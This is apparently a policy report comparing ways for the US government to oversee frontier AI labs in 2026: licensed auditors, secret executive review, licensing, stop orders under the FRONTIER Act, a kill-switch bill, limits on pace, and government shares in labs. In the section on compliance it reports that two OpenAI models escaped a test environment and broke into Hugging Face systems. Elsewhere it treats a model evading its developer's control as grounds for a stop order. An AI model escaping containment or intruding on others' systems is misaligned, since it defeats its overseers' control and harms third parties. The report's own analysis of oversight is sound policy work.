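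Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, or a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives rather than a few dishonest people.

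Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed. AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. A second engineer can remeasure a chimney's smoke, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. Because a lenient judgment is harder to expose than a false measurement, pressure from clients could do more damage in AI.

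### Boeing's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new aircraft, has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees. From 2009, Boeing itself managed the employees who acted on the agency's behalf. They did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017 with new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down if one sensor was faulty. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

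A House committee reported in 2020 that some of these employees knew that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator test, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. These employees did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who did this work felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

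IVOs would be separate companies, so the Boeing case is more relevant to the internal teams that labs are forming under the accord. But the FAA had also delegated so much that its own staff did not fully understand MCAS. A regulator that only reads IVO reports could similarly fail to understand the models it oversees, so CAISI has good reason to keep testing models itself.

Cost, the usual defense of delegation, is a much weaker argument for AI than for aviation. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The government could place evaluators in six AI labs for roughly $100 million a year.

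### Assigning, paying and rotating auditors

If Congress chooses IVOs, the Under Secretary should assign each lab an IVO by lottery from the licensed firms with the right skills. A lab could object only for a stated reason, such as a firm's ties to a competitor. The lottery should be public, so that officials can't send a hostile auditor to a lab they dislike. Labs couldn't choose their own auditors, which would remove part of the competition Ball wanted, but the government could still reward accurate IVOs with more work.

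Labs should pay for audits through a central fund. Under the July bill, an IVO with two equal clients would lose half its income if one left. If every lab paid a set fee to the Commerce Department, which then paid the IVOs, no lab could punish its auditor by leaving. The fee would be small, since a team of 20 people at $400,000 each costs $8 million a year, or 0.16 percent of the revenue of a lab that takes in $5 billion.

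IVOs also shouldn't sell other services to labs. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Ball also suggests making IVO staff sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

Rotating IVOs helps keep them independent, but each new one has to learn how the lab works. American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit change every five years but lets the company keep the same firm indefinitely. European law generally requires a new firm after ten years. Ten years is too long for AI, and an IVO that left after one would barely have learned how the lab works. A fixed term of three years, with a few months of overlap between the old and new IVOs, would be a sensible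 compromise. The lab should not be able to dismiss its IVO during the term.

Someone also has to check the auditors. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. CAISI could use that power to repeat a random fifth of each IVO's tests and publish how often the results differ. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also describes a yearly Government Accountability Office report on whether IVOs are independent of the industry, which would be useful but would come too late to correct a bad audit.

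### How private auditing scores

The ratings below compare the accord with the July text of the FRONTIER Act, without its emergency orders.

| Test | Accord | FRONTIER Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fail | Fail | Neither requires a lab to withstand a foreign intelligence service |
| Sight | Fail | Partial | Under the bill officials would get regular reports, but from an auditor the lab chose |
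| Stopping | Fail | Fail | Auditors can raise an alarm but cannot halt a model |
| Racing | Fail | Fail | A lab that takes extra time over safety still falls behind |
| Legitimacy | Fail | Partial | Congress has not voted on the accord; it would vote on the bill, which has yet to survive a change of party |
| Concentration | Pass | Pass | Labs stay independent, and the bill spares small ones the heaviest costs |
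| Political misuse | Fail, narrowly | Partial | The task force can press labs informally, while courts could review decisions under the bill |
| Talent and competition | Pass | Pass | Audits give researchers little reason to leave |
| Secrecy | Pass | Pass | Neither hides more than labs hide now, and the bill requires published reports |
| Provocation | Fail, narrowly | Pass | The head of American intelligence runs the task force, while the bill relies on private auditors and a civilian department |

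The bill's mark for sight would rise to a pass if Congress had IVOs assigned to labs by lottery and paid from a fund, and also extended the bill to labs with high spending and little revenue.

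## Giving government the power to delay or stop a model

An auditor or government evaluator who finds that a model is dangerous can only report it. Unless an official has the legal power to act on the report, the lab decides what happens next.

Stopping a model is technically simple while only the lab has the weights. The model runs on servers that the lab owns or rents, so the lab can hold back a release, cut off particular users or shut the model down. A government can order the lab to take any of these steps and enforce the order with fines, injunctions or prison. Once the lab has published the weights or a thief has copied them, nobody can recall the copies, so an order is much more effective before that happens.

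The government can get involved in three ways. Under voluntary review, a lab shows officials a model before release, and the officials can only ask it to wait. Under licensing, the lab has to wait until officials approve the model. Under a system of emergency orders, the lab can release a model without approval, but has to stop if an official tells it to.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a break with a hands-off policy. Trump had recently backed away from an earlier version, which Anthropic's Mythos model had partly inspired.

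The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A lab may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the lab and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the limit applies only to the time before the partners get the model.

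The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a bioweapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also has no procedure for handling alarming results, and it expressly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory license.

### Whether approval is now mandatory in practice

Officials finalized the framework in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner could not determine which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to the UK AI Security Institute because it depends on voluntary access. In December, Hashim and colleagues likewise wrote that a law requiring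 approval would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

A lab can still legally refuse to take part, but refusal looks risky because the government has other ways to restrict a model. The Commerce Department used export controls to limit access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Export-control law lets the department require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. A lab with foreign customers and staff can hardly operate under such a rule. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

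Government approval is probably close to mandatory for the largest labs, although no law requires it. The only evidence is the restricted models and the judgment of informed observers. As long as the rules are secret, outsiders can't count how many releases officials have delayed or refused.

The secrecy also helps big companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have read the rules, while open-source developers mostly missed the preview. A startup can't prepare for a test if it doesn't know what the test covers, and it has no published deadline to hold officials to. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

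### Licensing before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. A lab would need approval before releasing an advanced model, IVOs would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

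When the evidence about a model is unclear, licensing keeps it unreleased, while an emergency power leaves it in use. Licensing therefore gives the lab a strong reason to answer questions quickly.

A licensing law also has to settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, doubted the safety data for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, and thousands of affected babies were born in other countries. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no company could sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

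The thalidomide case is a good argument against treating a regulator's silence as approval, because the outcome depended on one stubborn reviewer. The 1962 rule has the opposite weakness, because an understaffed agency can hold up every product without refusing any. CAISI is short of staff, and OpenAI has proposed letting labs release their models if the agency misses a deadline. A better rule would give the regulator 30 days and one written extension, after which the lab could ask a court to order a decision. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime, but officials couldn't delay it indefinitely by doing nothing.

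A license requirement for release also doesn't cover models that a lab uses only in-house, so a lab could run its most dangerous system for a year without applying for a license.

### How an order under the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act would let labs release models without approval but give the Commerce Secretary the power to stop them. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached". The details below come from the July text, which the Office of Rep. Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

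The Secretary would have to find that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also be involved in one of three ways:

- It gives help, not otherwise publicly available, with a cyberweapon or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
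- It commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as assault or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The power would apply to developers in all three of the bill's tiers, including those too small to need an auditor. It would cover training and internal use as well as release. The Secretary could suspend the whole model, block certain users or uses, or allow the model only with specified safeguards. A suspension order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a lab could not escape the order by retraining the model slightly.

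Suppose an IVO finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and refers the matter to the Secretary. The timeline below starts when the Secretary serves an order on the lab and shows the latest date for each step.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A provisional order takes effect, based on a preliminary determination |
| 3 | The Secretary must have sent Congress the order and the basis for it |
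| 10 | The lab's last chance to request a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary must decide the case if the lab applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order, with a full written finding, has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | The first renewal expires |

Before day 0, the lab normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent, but has to explain why in writing.

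A provisional order can last 45 days and a final order another 90, so a model can be stopped for up to 135 days before any renewal. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, and three could extend the stop to 405 days. The Secretary must lift the order earlier if the danger has passed, and must respond within 14 days when a lab asks to have it lifted.

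A lab can shorten the first stage by requesting a hearing immediately. If it requests one on day 1 and the Secretary decides on day 31, the provisional order expires on day 38 unless a final order has replaced it. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the lab the information behind it. But the Secretary, who issued the order, also appoints any hearing officer and makes the final decision.

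A lab could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The lab could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The model would stay suspended during the case unless the judge decided otherwise. The judge could overturn a final order that was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but courts applying that standard usually defer to an agency on technical questions.

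These rules leave a serious gap, because a Secretary could stop a model for 45 days with a provisional order and let the order expire, and no ordinary court could examine it. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but a single order issued just before a launch could ruin it.

A lab that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A lab that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might be tempted to pay. The criminal penalty, up to 10 years in prison for anyone who willfully breaks an order, would worry its executives more.

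The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control order issued for that reason would be unenforceable. Officials could still act against a lab for a different stated reason, as the Pentagon did when it called Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

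On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

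Those thresholds are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The important difference is who decides whether to suspend a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He thinks the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are now, partly because state courts could no longer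 suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

The evaluators would not need a license, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone. Even so, Hashim thinks the draft handles lab security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

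Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms. Revising the preemption wording would not by itself change the court's role.

Anthropic's point about judges is reasonable. Involving a court need not be slow, because federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. Requiring the government to prove its whole case first is harder to justify, because the lab holds most of the evidence. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model for up to 14 days without a judge's approval and require approval for anything longer. The judge would then weigh the harm on both sides, with CAISI's technical assessment as evidence.

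### Making sure the lab can comply

A legal order to stop a model is useless if the lab can't carry it out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

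The bill would require labs to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users and shut down the whole system, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security could order a graduated response, which might mean slowing a model, limiting access to it or shutting it down completely. Labs would also have to preserve records, including the weights, for investigators. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

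The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. It could therefore exclude a lab that kept its strongest models in-house and sold little. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, it would have to put one department in charge, because the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's procedure exclusive.

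### Limiting the pace of development

A stop order deals with one model at a time, usually after someone has found a problem. If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, labs may produce new models faster than anyone can test them. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents one bill as a response. It would have CAISI track how far AI systems are improving themselves.

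The SAFE AI Act goes much further. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, without the 18-month wait that applies to most of the Act.

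On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a related scheme, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise those limits over time. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

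Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that labs could not go below without showing adequate safeguards.

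Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a lab rewards a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model a much better programmer without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab could therefore stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

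Kaplan's objections to using perplexity as the only measure are convincing, but they don't rule out limits on pace. Computing power is easier to check, because officials can count chips and inspect data centers. But a fixed limit on computing power allows more progress as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the effective computing power of a lab with a fixed supply grows by a factor of about 2.8 each year. To hold that growth to a factor of two, a regulator would have to cut the lab's actual computing power by about 29 percent a year. The regulator would also need to check whether the limit was working, using tests that labs can't see in advance.

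Unlike stop orders, limits on pace could reduce racing between American labs, because they apply to every American lab at once. Slowing Chinese labs as well would take an international effort like the one the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* requested.

### Stopping a safe model or missing a dangerous one

A government with the power to stop models will sometimes stop a safe one and sometimes miss a dangerous one. Suppose labs release 240 models over ten years, of which 10 are dangerous, and a good test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Officials would stop 9 dangerous models, miss 1, and stop 23 safe ones. About seven in ten stops would be mistakes, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

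If each mistaken stop lasts 45 days and costs the public $20 million a day in lost benefits, the 23 mistakes cost about $21 billion. Preventing one $1 trillion disaster would easily justify that. But if each of the 9 dangerous models would have caused only the statutory minimum of $1 billion in damage, the stops would save $9 billion and cost more than twice as much. If officials could clear the safe models in 14 days instead, the mistakes would cost about $6.4 billion, and the power would be worth having even if it saved only $9 billion. These figures are invented and ignore deaths, but they support a short first stop followed by a closer look.

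Licensing tends to cause unnecessary delay, while a government that relies on emergency orders is more likely to miss dangers. Delay is usually the less harmful mistake when a lab plans to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone. An emergency power is probably enough for a modest update to a chatbot that the lab can switch off.

Officials' own incentives can also bias their decisions. The public will blame a regulator for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product, which encourages too much caution. A government that wants to beat China or please a large company has the opposite bias. Both biases are easier to spot when officials publish their reasons.

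Officials could also use the power for purposes unrelated to safety. A Secretary might delay a critic's model, help a favored competitor, or demand a concession in return for not delaying a launch. The threat of an order could be enough, since a lab about to launch may prefer to give in quietly. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and notices to Congress help only after an order exists. Congress should therefore require officials to log every request to delay a model and send the log to the senior members of both parties on the responsible committees.

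### How the three designs score

The ratings compare three options: the review process under the June order, a law that requires approval before release, and the emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act. The ratings for the two laws assume that Congress adds the Kill Switch Act's shutdown requirements and regular drills.

| Test | Voluntary review | Licensing | Emergency orders | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
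| Weights | Fail | Fail | Fail | None of them keeps out a foreign intelligence service |
| Sight | Fail | Fail, narrowly | Fail | Licensing shows officials the models headed for release, but not those kept in-house |
| Stopping | Fail | Partial | Pass | The June order gives no power to stop a model; a license covers only release |
| Racing | Fail | Fail, narrowly | Fail | A lab that takes extra time still falls behind, though licensing makes every lab wait for approval |
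| Legitimacy | Fail | Partial | Partial | Congress would vote on the two laws, but neither has survived a change of party |
| Concentration | Fail, narrowly | Partial | Pass | Secret rules favor big labs; licensing costs weigh on small ones, though Congress can subsidize them |
| Political misuse | Fail | Partial | Partial | Courts could review refusals and final orders, but not a provisional order that simply expires |
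| Talent and competition | Pass | Partial | Pass | Only licensing delays every release, and a court could enforce its deadlines |
| Secrecy | Fail | Pass, if decisions are public | Pass | The White House has kept its framework secret; the FRONTIER Act requires published final orders |
| Provocation | Fail, narrowly | Pass | Pass | The NSA's role makes the current review look military, while a civilian department would run the others |

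Either law's mark for racing could rise to partial if it included the SAFE AI Act's limits on pace. That would depend on whether CAISI could measure progress well enough to notice when a lab exceeded its limit.

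## Taking an equity stake in an AI company

A government can order a lab to stop a model without owning any of the company. Some politicians and OpenAI want the government to own part of the labs anyway, mainly so that the public shares in the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants the public's shares to carry power over what the labs do.

### What shares can give a government

Shareholders normally receive any dividends the company pays, and they can make a gain by selling their shares. They also normally vote to elect the directors and to decide a few big questions, such as whether to merge with another company. They don't usually vote on when to release a product, because the directors and the executives they appoint decide that.

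Large investors often negotiate for additional rights. A board seat lets their nominee help choose the chief executive and approve the company's plans, and information rights let them see internal reports that other shareholders don't.

A contract can grant any one of money, votes, a board seat or information without the others. A company can issue shares with no votes, sell a large voting stake without a board seat, or appoint a director who owns no shares. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to the holder's influence, as golden shares show.

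### The terms of the Intel deal

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9 percent of the company, at an average price of $20.47. It funded the purchase with $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out (Intel, 2025). About $5.7 billion came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make secure chips for the Defense Department.

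The exact terms are in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shares | 274.6 million in return for the CHIPS money, at $20.74 each; 158.7 million held in escrow (by a third party) until Intel receives the Secure Enclave money, at $20.00 each |
| Votes | The government must vote as Intel's board recommends, with three exceptions |
| Board seat | None |
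| Information | No special rights |
| Warrants | A right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip-making business within five years |
| Resale | None for a year, then only through offerings to a broad group of investors |

The government may vote freely on a proposal that would break the agreement, stop Intel from carrying it out, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. These exceptions protect the government's dealings with Intel, and there is no explicit exception for public safety. At an AI lab, the last exception could matter in a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. If shareholders voted on whether to refuse military work, the government could vote in its own interest as a customer.

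The escrow terms also favor the government. If some of the Secure Enclave money never reaches Intel, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the shares set aside for the unpaid amount. If it paid none of the money, it would receive about 79 million shares.

The warrants penalize Intel if it gives up control of its chip-making business. At Intel's closing price of $56.28 on November 6, 2026, the government could have bought shares worth $13.5 billion for $4.8 billion, a gain of about $8.7 billion before accounting for the price drop that the new shares would cause. The penalty grows with the share price and disappears if the price falls below $20.

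In exchange for its shares, the government gave up some of the control it already had. The agreement ended most of Intel's obligations under its CHIPS grant, as far as the law allowed. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it. In a letter the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, a senator complained that Trump had handed over billions "with no meaningful strings attached". That description is fair except for Secure Enclave and the warrants.

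### How the government got the shares

Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit describe the pressure on Intel. In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, later told Intel's chief financial officer not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he couldn't predict what would follow. He also told Intel to consider the value of the administration's support, including with customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

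The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of grant money. Paisner sued in Delaware's Chancery Court in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April (Bloomberg Law, *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026). A hearing is due on December 10.

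The case matters beyond Intel because the government has made about 30 such deals. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary supports the lawsuit as a check that Congress has failed to provide, and argues that the administration stretched federal law to acquire the shares. Even if the courts uphold the Intel deal, the board's account suggests that a company may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" stake when the government also regulates it.

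### What the government has done with its stake

*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts the value of the government's shares at about $61 billion at Intel's record closing price on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6. The November value was still 2.75 times what the government paid. Intel's *Form 8-K* of September 5, 2025, registered the shares and warrants for possible resale. The one-year ban on selling has now ended, but the registration doesn't show that the government plans to sell.

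The government has also had influence that the agreement doesn't mention. In August 2026 Intel raised $20 billion by selling new shares, as Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Before announcing the sale, Tan called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for his support. Lutnick approved, but the government bought none of the new shares, so its percentage stake fell.

Intel's CEO, Tan, sought the US government's blessing for a secondary share offering, although the agreement didn't require him to. Newsquawk's *Intel (INTC) CEO sought US blessing for Intel's secondary offering* observes that a state shareholding tends to make routine fundraising political. The effect could be greater at a frontier lab, which needs huge amounts of outside money for computing power. Officials who could quietly discourage a share sale would have power over the lab that no court or legislature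 had approved.

### The proposals for AI labs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was privately suggesting a government stake well before the idea became public. In April 2026 he proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of AI's economic gains. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes more than a year of talks with the White House about donating 1 to 5 percent of the company, at no cost to taxpayers.

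On June 5, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month he said a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *It would make 'em rich*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned on the morning of June 5 that nationalizing AI would speed up a fusion of corporations and government.

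Sanders had announced his own plan three days before Trump spoke, and he released the bill's text on June 18. The bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, 2026). Companies that reach that size later would also have to pay, according to Newsday. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) provides for some companies to separate their AI business from the rest before the tax applies, which matters for labs inside larger firms, such as Google DeepMind.

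The shares would go into a fund that Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion. A seven-member commission would run the fund and use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The public would also be represented on company boards. Sanders's plan would come close to giving the state joint control, while Altman's would mainly distribute money.

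The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reported that Trump's statement surprised some of the companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out". According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), the Financial Times reported at the start of July that Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to give the government a 5 percent stake. Days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House.

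The September White House accord does not cover shares. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism in June for giving the public a stake. The method used with Intel, converting unpaid grants into shares, only works if a company has such grants. For a lab without any, the government would need a donation, money from Congress to buy shares, or a tax like Sanders's.

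### What 5 percent of a lab would decide

A 5 percent stake in a lab worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. If a fund held that stake and paid out 5 percent of its value every year, as Sanders's would, the payout would be about $7 a person each year. At the same rate, a $7 trillion fund would pay out about $1,000 a person, though Sanders would spend part of the money on health care, education and housing.

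Suppose the lab's shareholders vote on a proposal to delay every release until outside testers have finished, and the board opposes it. If the government has to vote with the board, as at Intel, its 5 percent counts against the proposal. If 52 percent of the other shares are in favor, they make up only 49.4 percent of the total, so the proposal fails, though it would have passed if the government had owned no shares.

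A government free to vote as it liked could decide a contest that close. But shareholders seldom vote on release decisions, so a 5 percent stake would rarely matter for safety.

A public fund with half the votes in an AI lab could block any decision that needed a majority. Since many small shareholders don't vote, it could probably also choose the directors, who can replace an executive who ignores safety. A stake that large would give the fund real power over the lab, but it would be close to nationalization.

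### The case for a public share

The financial argument for a stake is better than the safety argument. AI labs can become very valuable before they make a profit. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and Stan put the company's value at $850 billion that year. A tax on profits would collect little from such a company, while a shareholder gains as soon as its value rises. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI companies, a public stake would also return some of it to the public.

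Kalash argues for a stake as a return on the public resources that labs receive, which supports a donated or negotiated share more than a purchase. Buying shares with taxpayers' money would expose the public to large losses if the labs failed, and Lichtenberg calls such an investment "a bailout in a blazer". The fall in Intel's share price shows that a government would be unwise to plan its spending around a few technology stocks.

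Shares could also give the government access to information, but only if the contract provides for it. The government wouldn't learn from ordinary financial reports whether a lab had an unreleased model that could help someone make a bioweapon. A government-appointed director might find out, but might not be free to tell a regulator, because directors usually have to keep their company's secrets. A better contract would require the lab to send safety results directly to CAISI. A law could require the same from every lab without the government owning any shares.

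### An owner that also regulates

A government that owns part of an AI lab profits when the lab launches a successful product early, but as a safety regulator it sometimes has to delay the launch. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that OpenAI's plan raises this conflict. The US government faced a similar one when the Treasury owned most of General Motors while other agencies regulated its cars.

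The government would have little money at stake in a delay. If a three-month delay cut the value of a $1 trillion lab by 4 percent, the government's 5 percent stake would lose $2 billion, or about 0.03 percent of a federal budget of about $7 trillion. A careful official should be able to ignore a loss of that size.

A politician may find it harder. On July 2, 2026, Trump boasted on television that "we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months" on Intel. A president who talks that way has a reason to resent a regulator who lowers the share price. A fund as large as Sanders's would give voters a reason to resent the regulator too. If all its holdings fell by 4 percent, it would lose $280 billion, and the next annual payout would shrink by $14 billion. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund, and when Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half in 2016, he faced a furious reaction.

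If the government held unequal stakes in the labs, such as 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, decisions to delay Anthropic's models would look like attempts to help the government's investment in OpenAI, and some might be. Altman's proposal that all the leading labs contribute equity would reduce that suspicion. But a lab that declined might reasonably fear consequences like those Shapiro mentioned to Intel.

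A stake can also give the company influence over the government. Five percent of OpenAI would have been worth about $42 billion in June, and a company that gives its regulator a gift that large may expect some goodwill in return.

Intel warned investors in a filing that the government's interests may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the government's power over the laws affecting Intel might discourage other companies from making deals with it. Intel made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue abroad, and it warned that foreign governments might apply their subsidy laws or other restrictions to it. If Washington owned part of an AI lab, the lab's foreign government customers might also not trust it as a supplier.

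### Ways to reduce the conflict

Kalash's separate, non-voting fund would reduce the conflict if it had firm rules. The law could require the fund to hold the same percentage of every frontier lab, bar its managers from discussing the labs with regulators, and stop officials from telling it when to buy or sell. A chief executive would then have no reason to call the Commerce Secretary before raising money. These rules would remove most of the opportunity for informal pressure, but the government would still gain when the labs' share prices rose. Norway's oil fund largely avoids that problem by investing only abroad, but a country that wants a share of its own labs can't do the same.

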